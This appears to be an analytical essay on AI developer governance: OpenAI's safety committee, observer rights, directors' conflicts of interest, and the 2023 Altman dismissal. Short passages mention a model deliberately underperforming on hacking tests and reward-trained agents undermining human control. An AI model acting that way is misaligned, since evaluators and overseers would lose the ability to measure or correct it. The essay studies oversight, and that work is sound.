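The most recent description of the committee's role is rather vague. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each new stage. The company's conclusions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. A company that needs a committee's approval would normally say so, and say that the committee sees every major release, though OpenAI may only have meant that minor decisions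 don't need to go to a board committee. The post does show that the company's reviews begin well before release, so the committee could oversee each stage if managers bring it in.

### Watching the company's board

The chair of the SSC, currently Kolter, has the right to observe meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. The committee meetings could be more revealing than the main board's. At the compensation committee, for example, Kolter could learn whether executives lose part of their bonus if a launch is late.

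He is entitled to see only the board's regular papers and those about safety and security. A one-off paper about a large new customer might fall outside both categories unless someone decides that it raises a safety issue. He could still hear the discussion, but he would find it hard to ask good questions about a paper he hadn't read.

Christiano's observer seat, which the OpenAI Foundation announced, is less secure because the California agreement guarantees observer rights only to the committee's chair. What he may see depends on terms that OpenAI has not published and may be able to withdraw. He has some protection because shutting out one of the SSC's two independent members would reflect very badly on OpenAI.

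The Foundation's right of access to the company's staff and technology gives it a stronger way to get information. The SSC could use this right to question engineers directly or order its own tests, although it has no known staff of its own to run them.

### No vote, and usually no duty

In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected investors' attempt to hold two board observers liable, as though they were directors, for misleading documents in a share offering. Unlike directors, the observers could not vote or be removed by stockholders, and their loyalty was to the firm that had placed them on the board.

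An observer seat suits a safety body quite well because Kolter and Christiano can listen to a discussion about revenue without having to give revenue any weight.

The disadvantage is that observers cannot make the board do anything. They cannot propose motions and do not count towards the quorum. The California agreement does not expressly entitle Kolter to speak, although a board that invited the chair of the SSC would be unlikely to refuse to hear him.

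### When a board can shut an observer out

Investors often ask for an observer seat when they put money into a young company, and many of their contracts follow a model agreement from the National Venture Capital Association. The model agreement lets the company withhold papers or ask the observer to leave in order to protect trade secrets, avoid a conflict of interest or keep legal advice confidential. The company can also exclude an observer who represents a competitor.

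The exception for legal advice matters most for safety. Conversations between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged, so an opponent in a lawsuit can't demand to know what was said. If an outsider is in the room, the company may lose that protection. After an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, the board's frankest discussion of what went wrong may well be with its lawyers, who could advise sending the observers out. The Foundation and the company could try to avoid this by agreeing to share legal advice in their common interest, but courts don't always accept such agreements.

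The California agreement gives Kolter "full observation rights" and lists no exceptions. These rights are broader than an investor would usually get. The detailed terms, which OpenAI has not published, may contain exceptions.

Companies have much less freedom to withhold information from directors than from observers. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a company generally cannot withhold privileged advice from a director. It recognised a few exceptions, such as when the board has openly formed a special committee without that director, or when the director and the company are so clearly in conflict that the director could not expect the company's lawyers to represent him.

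A board can also avoid its observers by making decisions outside meetings. Directors can talk by phone or over dinner, and Delaware law lets them act without a meeting if they all consent in writing. Kolter has some protection against this at OpenAI because three of his colleagues on the SSC are company directors and would have to sign, but he relies on them to tell him.

### What they may tell the safety body

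Delaware courts make an exception to a director's duty of confidentiality when a stockholder has put the director on the board to represent it. In *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024), the Court of Chancery considered whether the exception covered a director of the biotechnology company Illumina who had passed privileged information to the investor Carl Icahn. Icahn's firm employed the director and had campaigned for his election, but the court decided that this was not enough. The exception would have applied only if the firm had a contractual right to the seat or enough votes of its own to fill it, or if the director owed fiduciary duties to the firm.

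The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) seem to meet that test, because they elect directors with their own special stock. Their appointees probably have more freedom to report back than people assume. The appointees would still have to act in the company's interests, so they could not share secrets if doing so would harm the company. A contract or board policy could also narrow that freedom.

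The exception does not cover an unrelated institute that employs a director. Carnegie Mellon University, where Kolter works, has no right to hear what he learns at OpenAI, and neither does Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Kolter or Christiano could know that a model had failed an important test and not be free to tell the colleagues best able to explain why.

Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, news that it is about to delay its best model could move its share price. US securities law penalises people who trade on such information or pass it on improperly. The LTBT's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which reduces the temptation to trade on it, but they would still need to promise to keep the news confidential.

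An observer's confidentiality obligations depend almost entirely on the contract. Kolter must be able to share what he hears with the rest of the SSC, or his seat would serve little purpose. The public doesn't know whether he may also share it with the other Foundation directors or with an outside expert he wants to consult.

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms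 the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

These researchers can examine things that never reach a board, such as unfinished models and training data, but their access has limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo's researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of access has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen it.

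Apollo can tell the public what it finds but cannot stop a release. The SSC can, but it may know only what managers have told it. They would be more useful to each other if Apollo could take a worrying result straight to Kolter without asking the company first.

### Microsoft's eight months as an observer

Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman and told Microsoft only minutes before the public. Later that month, as Altman returned, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on its board.

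The board Microsoft observed belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit, so an investor was now watching the safety body. Kolter and Christiano do the reverse, watching the for-profit company on the nonprofit's behalf. Microsoft had influence without a vote because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and, during the crisis, had offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. An observer seat provides the warning it had lacked.

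Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It said it was satisfied with the new board's progress and no longer needed the seat. Regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States had been looking into its relationship with OpenAI, and giving up the seat removed one sign of influence. Apple had reportedly been about to take a similar seat, but OpenAI decided to have no observers and to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

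Microsoft could lose its seat without much harm because its money and computers still gave OpenAI good reason to keep it informed. The SSC has no such leverage. If its chair stopped attending the company's board meetings, he would have to decide whether to halt a model largely on the basis of what managers chose to tell him. The California agreement is therefore valuable because it gives the right to attend those meetings to whoever chairs the SSC, so the right will continue after Kolter leaves.

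### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its board's safety and risk committee. The LTBT elected both directors who sat on it in October 2026, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. A company's board normally decides who sits on its committees, so the trust may not have chosen them for this one. No founder or investor is a member, which is a stronger form of separation than at the SSC, which has three company directors.

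KSL does not describe the committee's powers, and there is no public evidence that the committee can stop anything. Delaware law would allow Anthropic's board to give it a veto over releases, but the board could revoke that veto by an ordinary vote. The Foundation, by contrast, has promised California that the SSC will keep its authority. If Anthropic's committee can only advise, its two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, would need two more votes to win a majority on the seven-member board. They also cannot settle a disagreement between themselves by majority vote.

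Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board learned of a decision to deploy a dangerous model but did not make it. A safety committee in that process would receive reports, and it could question the decision and ask the full board to intervene. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public benefit purpose, but the warning gives no particular committee the power to make it do so.

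Narasimhan and Liddell have one advantage over Kolter and Christiano. As directors, they can vote on the company's budget and leadership, inspect its records and hear its lawyers' advice, and their colleagues cannot easily exclude them from meetings. If Anthropic gave their committee a veto, the committee would combine a director's access with the SSC's power. Its members would still owe duties to Anthropic's stockholders, and they would have to consider the cost of a delay, which OpenAI Group's directors do not have to do on safety questions.

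## Conflicts of interest and recusal

Zico Kolter chairs the committee that decides whether OpenAI has tested its models well enough. He also co-founded a company that OpenAI uses to test them. Many other people who oversee AI developers have similar ties, which boards usually deal with through disclosure, recusal or resignation.

### Which remedy fits which conflict

A director has a personal conflict when a decision affects their own money, family or friends. An institutional conflict comes from the director's other employer. For example, a director who also runs a think tank may want to publish a report that embarrasses the developer, or may want to stay on good terms with a possible donor. A director has a conflict of role when judging work they are responsible for. A director who designed a safety test may be reluctant to find fault with it in a committee review, even with no money at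 stake.

Disclosure lets colleagues discount what a conflicted director tells them. It takes almost no effort, and it is often enough for a small shareholding or an old job. It works less well for close relationships, because nobody knows how much to discount the opinion of a director whose brother-in-law runs the research team.

Recusal suits a conflict confined to one decision, such as a contract with the director's own company. It doesn't suit friendships, which affect too many decisions. It also does little about institutional conflicts, since a director employed by a think tank still works there after leaving the room. When a conflict comes from a director's role, recusal often removes the person who understands the work best.

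Resigning from one of the two positions ends an institutional conflict, but it doesn't end a personal tie such as a marriage or friendship. The organisation also loses the director's help, even on subjects where there was no conflict.

### The seat that came with a grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on the dangers of AI, recommended giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was still purely a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the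 money.

It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Few organisations would have been as frank about their ties to OpenAI as Open Philanthropy was, but the ties were serious. Karnofsky was about to help supervise OpenAI, which employed his future brother-in-law. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind were the most important AI companies to work with, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky's roles also conflicted, because Open Philanthropy, which he ran, planned to review each year whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and so would be assessing his work as a director. Open Philanthropy did not mention anyone recusing themselves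 from the decision.

In a critical blog post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the real benefit to OpenAI was the endorsement of a respected safety funder. If so, Open Philanthropy had another reason not to criticise OpenAI, because criticism would reflect badly on its own largest grant in the field.

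It is hard to tell what the seat achieved. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed it with Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also admitted that it is difficult to show what any one director changed. This is true of most directors, and it makes a director with a conflict of interest hard to assess afterwards.

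Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei tied him to a competitor after she and Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. He left OpenAI's board the same year. Recusal would have been impractical by then, because he would have had to leave the room whenever the directors discussed competition, hiring or the timing of a release.

He remained at Open Philanthropy, which funds many of the groups that study and criticise AI developers. When he moved to a think tank in 2024, he explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he wanted his part in funding decisions to be less ambiguous, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being. He joined Anthropic's staff in early 2025.

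### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. OpenAI (2021) cited her expertise in AI policy when it appointed her. She previously worked at Open Philanthropy, the center's main founding donor.

In October 2023 the center published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. They argued that governments and companies should convince others that they mean what they promise about AI by doing things that would harm them if they were bluffing. One example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released something similar. The three contrasted this restraint with the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off elsewhere.

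The New York Times reported that Sam Altman complained to Toner that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising a rival. He told colleagues that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, and he was worried because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later alleged that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She and other directors dismissed him that November, and she left the board as part of the deal for his return.

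Altman had a reasonable point, since directors usually raise complaints in private and a regulator could have quoted the passage against OpenAI. But Toner was a director of a nonprofit, so she owed her loyalty to its mission and not to the reputation of its products. A paper on how to tell sincere safety promises from empty ones arguably served that mission. The criticism was also fairly mild and concerned events already well known in the field.

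Disclosure and recusal would not have helped much. Disclosing Toner's board seat to readers would not have reassured Altman, who was upset because a director had written the paper. At OpenAI, she had no vote to recuse herself from. At Georgetown, recusal would have meant leaving the best-known AI company out of her research on AI companies. A promise to show fellow directors passages about OpenAI before publication, without giving them a veto, would have been easy for her to keep and might have prevented the quarrel.

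### Christiano's recusal

Paul Christiano resigned as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in April 2024 to become head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

He is still a senior adviser there. The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that he was joining the board that, in his work as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from "all model evaluations".

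The second part covers every company's models, for good reason. Test results for a model from Anthropic or Google would be valuable to OpenAI, and those companies might hesitate to show CAISI an unreleased model if an OpenAI Foundation director would see the results. Federal criminal law also generally forbids government employees to work on matters in which an organisation they serve as a director has a financial interest. The Foundation owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI Group, so a narrower recusal would have been risky for him.

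The recusal limits Christiano's role in testing models, the part of CAISI's work that most needs his knowledge. The Foundation cited his experience of such testing as a reason for appointing him. If a model from one of OpenAI's rivals performed suspiciously badly on hacking problems, CAISI's staff might be unable to tell whether it was weak or deliberately underperforming. Few people in government know more about that question than Christiano, but the recusal would bar the staff from asking him. He can still help with other work, such as general technical standards, although almost any standard for advanced AI affects OpenAI and might count as a related matter.

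On the other hand, he has announced no recusal from the OpenAI Foundation's work, though a few cases might have been expected to require one. METR, one of the groups that OpenAI has given special access to its models, began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. He may have to weigh METR's findings as a member of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots to behave as people want. He doesn't seem protective of the method, since he warned in his statement on joining the board that training AI agents to earn as much reward as possible could lead them to undermine human control.

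Readers questioned him about his past at OpenAI in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage it, and that he had not said so publicly before. He also said that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and has none now. OpenAI told former employees in 2024 that it would not enforce such promises, so this one probably doesn't restrict him today. His long silence about it is a more reasonable concern, because the public may one day depend on him to say that something has gone wrong.

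One critic in the discussion had resigned over the appointment from Constellation, a Berkeley research center where Christiano's ideas are influential. The critic thought affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the critic, to behave with less integrity, and expected Christiano to stop speaking honestly about AI companies. Others noticed that he had softened his tone because he was now a director. Even so, he put the risk of catastrophe from his own industry at 15 percent, which few directors would do.

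### Kolter's testing company

Kolter's other company, Gray Swan, looks for ways to make AI models misbehave and sells software to prevent it. OpenAI mentioned his roles there and at the engineering firm Bosch when it appointed him in 2024. Gray Swan has grown since. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced in May that the company had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers. AI developers had cited its work in 11 recent system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and risks.

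The announcement calls Kolter the chief scientist of Gray Swan, while his website says chief technical advisor. Both describe him as a co-founder. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October the company was still helping OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test models before release.

Kolter's financial interest in Gray Swan could influence him in either direction. If he kept delaying OpenAI's models as chair of the SSC, he might put Gray Swan's business with a prestigious customer at risk. But if he kept asking for more testing, he would increase demand for what Gray Swan sells. He also has a conflict of role, because Gray Swan's results may be part of the evidence that the SSC reviews before a release. If the tests were poorly designed, he would have to criticize his own company's work.

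Gray Swan also works for OpenAI's competitors. Kahn reports that it runs private contests for AI developers in which vetted participants attack models, sometimes with the safeguards removed. Its chief scientist could learn where a rival's unreleased model is weak and would have to keep that from his colleagues at OpenAI.

No recusal terms for Kolter appear to be public, nor does the size of his stake in Gray Swan or the amount OpenAI pays the company. The simplest rule would be for him to recuse himself whenever the committee considers Gray Swan's work. But if Gray Swan tests most of OpenAI's major models, he would miss the committee's most important decisions.

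His absence would also make a release harder to halt. With everyone voting, he and Christiano need only one of the committee's three dual directors to halt it. Without him, Christiano needs two, because a two-to-two tie would not stop the release. A strict recusal rule could therefore make the committee less independent of the company.

Recusing Kolter from a narrower set of questions would be better. Christiano could lead the discussion of whether Gray Swan's tests were any good, and Kolter could return for the vote on the release. OpenAI could also use a different company to test anything the committee has doubts about, though it would then lose some of the best testers available.

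### Directors who buy from OpenAI

Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten Foundation directors in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It left out Kolter, who belongs on the list by the same standard.

| Director | Other business | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Private investments | Holds stakes in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy |
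| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Customer |
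| Zico Kolter | Co-founder of Gray Swan | Sells safety testing to OpenAI |

These ties vary a lot in strength. A three-month delay to a new model would hardly affect BNY, which, as a bank, also has good reason to fear models that are skilled at hacking. Taylor and D'Angelo have more at stake because their companies build products on OpenAI's models, and better models improve those products.

OpenAI Group's charter already requires directors to ignore "any other interest" on safety questions, a phrase that must cover their own businesses. If the board also required recusal, the six directors on this list would have to sit out a vote on delaying a flagship model. That would leave three of the nine directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, to vote, and any two of them could decide the outcome.

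### Who decides that a director is independent?

OpenAI promised the California Attorney General that a majority of its directors would be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. The directors therefore judge one another's independence, and each has some reason to be lenient with colleagues who will also judge them.

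A majority of the nine directors, at least five, must be independent. Only three have no commercial tie in the table, so OpenAI can meet the condition only if its board decides that at least two of the others are independent anyway. That may be fair for the two bankers. But OpenAI has not said which directors it counts as independent or what standard it uses, and Not For Private Gain rated the company as potentially noncompliant.

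OpenAI also promised that only independent directors would sit on its audit, compensation and nominating committees. On the strictest view, the same three people would have to fill all three committees, and two of them already serve on the SSC.

California required that the chair of the SSC not be a director of the company, but it did not bar the chair from having business ties with the company. Kolter, who sells OpenAI a service, meets this condition.

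Stock exchanges use numerical tests, which are clearer but can be lenient. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director generally cannot count as independent if he is an executive of a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $200,000 or 5 percent of the recipient's annual revenue, whichever is larger. If a developer had revenue of $40 billion, a customer could pay it nearly $2 billion a year and the customer's chief executive could still count as an independent director of the developer. The rule is much tougher on small suppliers. With 20 customers, Gray Swan would get 5 percent of its revenue from the average one, so OpenAI's payments could easily cause a Gray Swan executive to fail the test. Nasdaq also expects boards to consider other relationships that might interfere with a director's judgment.

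Delaware courts have sometimes looked well beyond financial ties when deciding whether directors are independent. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), two Stanford professors on Oracle's board investigated claims that other directors had traded on inside information. The accused included another Stanford professor and wealthy benefactors of the university. Neither investigator's job was at risk, but the Court of Chancery held that they had not shown they were independent. A judge who took the same approach to AI developers would have many ties to examine.

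State legislators made such challenges harder in 2025. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, courts now generally presume that the director is disinterested in a disputed deal unless the director is a party to it. A stockholder needs substantial and specific facts to overcome the presumption. This gives the board's finding more weight at Anthropic, and will at OpenAI if it lists its shares.

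### Trustees with other jobs

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which would be the most obvious personal conflict. But most of them work for or lead other institutions, and Anthropic hasn't treated the conflicts from those roles consistently.

Jason Matheny, one of the first five trustees, stepped down in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he ran. Eighteen months later the trustees appointed Richard Fontaine, whose think tank also publishes research on AI policy, including the export controls on computer chips that Anthropic has campaigned for. The two institutions' work may differ enough to justify the different decisions, or Matheny may have been more cautious.

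Christopher Stubbs gave up his role advising Harvard, an Anthropic customer, on generative AI a few weeks before he became a trustee. He may or may not have done this to avoid a conflict of interest.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's departure raises a harder problem, because he left the trust to work for Anthropic. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company beforehand. But trustees who know that a senior job may follow have a reason to stay on good terms with management, and recusal doesn't help when no job has been offered yet. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would address this, but it would deter some good candidates.

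### What research on friendly boards has found

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), the economists Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied whether directors supervise a chief executive less strictly when they share ties such as the same university, home region or military service. They examined Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. By the usual tests, 87 percent of the boards were independent, but only 62 percent were once social ties were also counted. Chief executives whose boards passed both tests earned about $3 million a year less and were more likely to be dismissed for poor results.

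Companies may also choose directors who already like them. In *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012), Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy studied stock analysts who later became formally independent directors of companies they had covered. Before they were appointed, 82 percent of their published recommendations were to buy the stock, compared with 57 percent for other analysts.

*Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, uses a simpler measure: the fraction of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. As this fraction rose, boards paid chief executives more and became less likely to dismiss them for performing badly. The average fraction was a little under half. At OpenAI Group it is seven out of nine, since only Altman and D'Angelo were directors before Altman became chief executive in 2019. At Anthropic, where Dario Amodei has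 been chief executive from the start, every other director joined with him or after him. But the measure is a poor guide there because it treats directors who joined later as the chief executive's choices, when the trust chose three of them.

These studies concern pay, dismissals and stock tips, and directors may be more careful about a dangerous model than they are about pay. The companies with friendly boards may also have differed in other ways. Still, friendly boards seem to be worse at dismissing a failing chief executive, which is probably the closest thing in an ordinary company to stopping a product that the chief executive wants to release.

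### Expertise without ties

The usual defense of people like Christiano and Kolter is that nobody else could do the job. Most people who understand how advanced models fail learned it at one of a few companies, or at institutes that work closely with them. The social circle is small too. One commenter on Hoffman's post about Karnofsky's board seat began by disclosing a friendship with the person who was the main link between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI.

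Some evidence suggests that ties can be useful. Breno Schmidt's *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015) found that investors reacted better to a takeover by a company with a friendly board when the chief executive needed more advice, but worse when the board's main job was to restrain him. Safety oversight involves both advice and restraint. Researchers may tell a director they know and respect about a strange test result while they are still unsure what it means, but the same director may find it harder to vote against them.

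One reader of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* suggested that a few thoughtful people join the big organisations and argue from within, accepting that they could say less in public, while the rest stay independent and speak freely. Another reader asked why anyone should have to choose. This division is sensible as long as the independent group gets enough information to criticise the insiders, but it fails if all the best people end up inside.

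The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar problem, because many of the scientists who know most about a new drug have worked for its maker or a competitor. Federal law lets the agency waive a conflict when it needs an adviser's expertise, but the agency has to publish the conflict and its reasons for the waiver before the meeting. OpenAI could publish a similar waiver for Kolter, stating how much it pays Gray Swan, why the committee needs him despite the conflict, and who takes the chair when the committee discusses Gray Swan's results.

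## Dependence on the company being overseen

Recusal can keep a conflicted director out of a decision, but it doesn't help when a whole safety body depends on the developer for money, staff or information, because every member then has the same conflict. Such a body may have full legal power over the company and still be unable to use it. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back five days later.

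### Five days in November 2023

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, came from outside the company. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive for any reason. Investors had no vote, and TIME noted that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

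On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman. They announced the decision the next day, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (quoted in Courthouse News), but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

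Over the weekend, Microsoft, other investors and many of OpenAI's executives pressed the directors to reverse the decision. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

On Monday the staff released a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. The staff wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed that day, and *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that the final number was above 750. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

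Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back as CEO. Some investors had considered suing the directors, but the board gave way without a lawsuit. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not return to the board until March 2024.

### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could choose OpenAI's chief executive, but the company relied mostly on employees who could quit and on resources that belonged to others. Its models ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had rights to most of its technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that his company was "below them, above them, around them". OpenAI's employees held equity in a business worth more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put in doubt an imminent sale of some of their shares to investors.

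In their letter, the staff accused the directors of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Legally, the directors had a point, since they answered to the nonprofit's purpose and not to the company's investors. But if OpenAI had been destroyed, its researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, with the same computers, under a board that answered to ordinary stockholders. The directors' last resort would have made things worse by their own standards, so they had little bargaining power.

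Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had signed the letter because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The number of signatures therefore probably overstates his support. Once employees expected most of their colleagues to leave, even someone who agreed with the board had a good reason to sign.

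### A failed structure or a badly used power?

McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, Piedmont Exedra reports. By 2024 she no longer believed that companies could govern themselves. In an article in The Economist, she and Toner argued that self-regulation without outside oversight would be unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". On this view, the directors' skill made little difference, because any board that dismissed a popular chief executive would have faced the same investors, staff and offer from Microsoft.

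Others think the directors were right to have the power to dismiss Altman but used it badly. They did not explain their decision to the staff and had no successor ready who would stand by it. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, found in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but had rushed, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the two directors who supervised it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

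Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit, which he lost, gave evidence for both readings. Courthouse News reports that Nadella called the board's conduct "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers about its reasons. He had worried that employees would leave en masse, and wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had offered little justification for it.

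The directors acted on concerns that had built up over time. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Courthouse News reports that McCauley said "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman. Murati described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

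Telling the staff some of this in 2023 would have helped. But Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever, who both worked under Altman, had supplied the documents behind the decision, so publishing the evidence would have exposed them. The directors also could not easily have consulted more widely beforehand, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he found out.

The directors could not count on their own sources either. While Murati was the board's interim chief executive, she was also in touch with Altman about his possible return. He texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

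The directors handled Altman's dismissal badly partly because they depended on his subordinates for evidence and for a replacement, so their mistakes are hard to separate from their dependence on the company. A board with its own investigators and an outside successor ready to start might have kept more of the staff, but the company would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

### Learning about ChatGPT from Twitter

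Toner also testified that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". The directors had complete legal control over the company, but they could not question the launch because they had not heard about it.

Keach Hagey described two more examples in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. In late 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the outside directors learned of it only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

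Toner's request for paperwork is the more useful example for a safety body because she could make the same request again. But a director has to know about a decision before asking for the papers. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now receives briefings before major releases, which should keep a release from surprising it the way ChatGPT surprised the board, but the company's leaders give those briefings. The committee would rely less on hallway meetings if employees had a private way to contact it. Such a channel might have been useful in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

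### A fortune in one company's shares

The nonprofit's weakness in 2023 did not come from its financial interest in the company. It held about 2 percent of the business, according to Reuters, though it also had a right to any profits above a cap on investors' returns. The restructuring gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion and ended its right to profits above the cap.

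Not For Private Gain estimated that the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, based on a March funding round in which investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the stake shrank to 22.3 percent, worth roughly $190 billion. Removing a director over the Foundation's objection would then have required 86 percent of the other stock, down from 90 percent.

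Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in this one company, so a safety decision that lowers the company's value also reduces the Foundation's wealth. The table shows what each safety body would lose if a delayed release cut the developer's value by 1 percent. The 2023 figure uses a valuation of $80 billion and leaves out the claim on profits above the cap.

| Safety body | Value of its stake | Loss from a 1% fall |
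|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, November 2023 | $1.6 billion | $16 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $130 billion | $1.3 billion |
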